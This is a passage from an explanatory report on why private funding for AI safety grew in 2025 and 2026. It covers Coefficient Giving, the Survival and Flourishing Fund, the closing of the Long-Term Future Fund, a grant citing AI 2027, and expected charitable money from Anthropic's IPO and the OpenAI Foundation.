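The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave several reasons for the larger increase in 2026. Many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, and the grantmaker's own timeline had shortened "largely in response to rapid progress in capabilities". The other influences were the rise of agentic coding, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of AI. This is the clearest statement of motive from any large funder, and apart from expert opinion, all the reasons concern AI models, products or the revenue from those products. The grantmaker mentioned neither METR nor AI 2027, although METR's graph may still have shaped the grantmaker's sense of how fast capabilities were improving.

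The grantmaker took over in roughly the spring of 2025, so the growth in AI grants coincides with a new person in charge as well as with the forecasts and o3. Biosecurity grants, which the same person oversees, also doubled that year. An ambitious new manager could explain both increases, but so could a forecast about AI, since the two risks are connected.

#### Did its methods change?

Coefficient Giving's grantmaking changed in ways that make sense if transformative AI is coming soon. *Claire Zabel* describes a team looking for projects that would be especially useful in that case. Zabel launched the team in 2025, possibly before the forecasts. In the spring of 2026, colleagues worked on speeding up grants in general, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its lead investigator. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to bring mathematicians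 into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation.

It also put large sums into experienced people. Its biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funder also wants staff at the leading AI companies to start their own projects, and launched a programme to find and fund such founders.

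But Coefficient thought most of the work would be worth doing even if AGI came late, and its other AI teams plan for a range of timelines. Epoch AI's $68 million grant covers three years, and Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two.

The grantmaker did not visibly pull back when forecasts lengthened in late 2025. Its short-timelines team continued, and total commitments were on course to almost triple the following year. The push for faster grants came after Claude Opus 4.5, at about the time forecasters were bringing their dates forward again. That timing fits the grantmaker's own account that it was persuaded mostly by the models.

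#### A comparison with global health

Coefficient also funds work that has little to do with AI, including charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. By mid-2026 it had raised this to $1 billion, nearly six times the original sum (GiveWell 2026). Its AI safety commitments were on track to reach about three times the previous year's total.

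The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures and other donors to give more in future, according to a statement quoted by EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds. Coefficient wanted to fill gaps now and create opportunities for those donors. It gave the same reason for its AI grants, but also cited AI timelines. It argued that money is worth more today than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

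So Coefficient was willing to speed up its giving sharply in a field with no pressing AGI deadline, solely because it expected more wealth. Some of the growth in AI safety funding would probably have happened even if nobody's timeline had changed. The wealth was also new. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) described Good Ventures as already approaching the rate at which its founders would give away their fortune in their lifetimes.

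### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, when the fund had expected $10 million to $20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of this as going to AI. The round may at first look like a response to the forecasts.

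But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually spends more than it expects. The table combines each year's rounds, using the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Year | Estimate beforehand | Total distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million expected |

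The largest total came in 2023, before METR's post or AI 2027, although $9.6 million of it came through another programme, Lightspeed Grants. Without that money, 2025 would have a slightly larger total than 2023. Either way, the increase is well within the fund's normal variation.

Tallinn's budget also depended on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Under a five-year pledge, he promised to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price each year. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that this came to $42 million for 2024 and that he gave $51 million. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest in light of his timelines, he replied, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". The break-even calculation assumes that there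 are good projects still in need of money, which Tallinn doubted.

#### Who paid for AI 2027?

Tallinn helped to pay for AI 2027. A commenter on the same post thanked him, saying that the AI Futures Project and AI 2027 "got off the ground in significant part" because of him. After AI 2027 was published, the AI Futures Project received the largest sum listed in SFF's 2025 round, $2.035 million, of which $500,000 depended on donations from others. METR was recommended for $548,000, most of which also depended on donations from others.

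Money did follow the forecasts in the literal sense that it went to the people who made them. But Tallinn had backed the AI Futures Project before the scenario was published, so his later support doesn't show that it changed his mind about AI. The scenario's success may have helped the project win a larger grant.

SFF's method makes it hard to tell why an applicant received a grant. Twelve evaluators each estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. Tallinn entered similar estimates of how much he wanted to rely on each evaluator, and software simulated how the evaluators would divide the money. He could then adjust the results. The fund published how much each group of evaluators recommended, but did not explain individual grants.

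The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It set aside $6 million to $12 million of that for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The self-enhancement round is partly meant to help people keep pace with AI, but a funder that believed only a few years remained would be unlikely to start funding carbon capture. The estimate for the main round still rose by 40% from 2025.

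### A fund that closed while money was growing

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 small grants, totaling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. It often paid for a person's first project in AI safety, so it mattered to newcomers out of proportion to its size.

The fund's lead explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF*. Its managers thought they had more valuable things to do with their time, and some of the unusual grants they liked best created legal risks for the fund's parent organisation. Many other funders had also entered the field since 2017. The lead mentioned the fast pace of AI progress but did not cite a forecast. The lead also thought it was as exciting a time as any to start making grants.

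Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. EA Funds wants it to make small grants early because a great deal of money is coming and too few organisations exist to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. This argument for acting quickly is based on when donors will get rich, though it depends indirectly on AI continuing to improve.

Government money is also hard to trace to the forecasts. Canada and Germany backed Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, about 18 months after AI 2027 was published, and the summer's security incidents were a much more recent reason to act.

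### The grant that cites AI 2027

The clearest link between the scenario and a funding decision is a $30,000 grant from Scott Alexander, who had turned AI 2027 into a readable story. The grant went to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels presents AI scenarios to European policymakers. Alexander gives grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and in 2025 he funded 42 of 654 applications. Explaining this choice in *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) wrote that the response to AI 2027 in America had been encouraging.

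Alexander already had ties to the group. In a note preserved on the wiki page *AI Futures Project*, he said that he was not employed by the group and only rewrote some of its drafts, and that he had gone on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to promote its work. The audience's response encouraged him because it suggested that policymakers might listen to scenarios. He did not say that the response had changed his own timeline.

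The Brussels team's project did not result from the grant either. Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025) shows that the team had already published its five scenarios by 10 July 2025. The centre's account of the method acknowledges informal exchanges with the AI 2027 team, but the Brussels team deliberately covered several futures, from slower progress to an intelligence explosion.

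Almost all the money went toward 85% of one analyst's salary from January to April 2026, according to the accounts in Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*. The team tested more than forty policy options, published the twenty that held up in all five scenarios, and briefed officials. It had told funders that the work would go much more slowly without more money. The scenario's reception therefore helped fund about four months of safety work by someone who was already doing it.

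In the same round, Alexander also gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 for computing to generate a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. The idea came from a post that Alexander had helped to write for the AI Futures Project's blog. The post was sceptical of the idea that stories of dangerous AI might make AI dangerous, and it ended by joking that, if they did, someone could fix the problem by writing such books. Silverbook offered to generate them. The grant had nothing to do with the dates the group had forecast.

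The two grants total $35,000, less than 0.01% of what private funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The forecasts could have influenced much more funding, since funders rarely explain individual grants in public. But when Coefficient explained a billion-dollar budget at length, it gave other reasons.

### Money from the AI companies

The wealth that funders were preparing for became easier to measure in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

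Less than a month earlier, the same pledge had been worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Its value then grew by about 40%, although the founders had not promised a larger percentage of their wealth. The value could fall just as quickly, and Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge is not binding.

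Nobody knows how fast such fortunes will turn into grants. Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and estimated that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor pointed out that this estimate assumes donors will give roughly 10% of their philanthropic capital a year, while rich Americans in earlier booms gave away about 1 to 1.5% of their wealth. At the lower rate, the $37 billion would be about $4 billion to $6 billion. That would still be several times what private funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, but donors will divide it among many causes, including global health and animal welfare.

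Anthropic's flotation cannot have been a direct source of the growth in 2025 and most of 2026, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The prospect of this money can explain why funders started building organisations early. Some AI money had also begun to arrive from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but was expected to give about $250 million in 2026.

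This wealth depends far more on model releases than on AI 2027. Customers pay for models that work, and that revenue raises the companies' value, so shareholders have more to give. A forecast can also raise a share price if investors believe it, and Kokotajlo feared something close to this when he imagined companies using his scenario in their pitches. But Anthropic's revenue came from people using Claude, who would have paid for it whether or not they had read about the scenario.

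Employees at AI companies could also create safety jobs through donations, without changing careers themselves. Many of them worry about what they are building but stay. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has offered to match employees' donations by up to three to one. At the highest rate, an engineer who gives $100,000 in shares directs $400,000 to charity. If the money goes to a safety organisation, it could pay someone else to do safety work.
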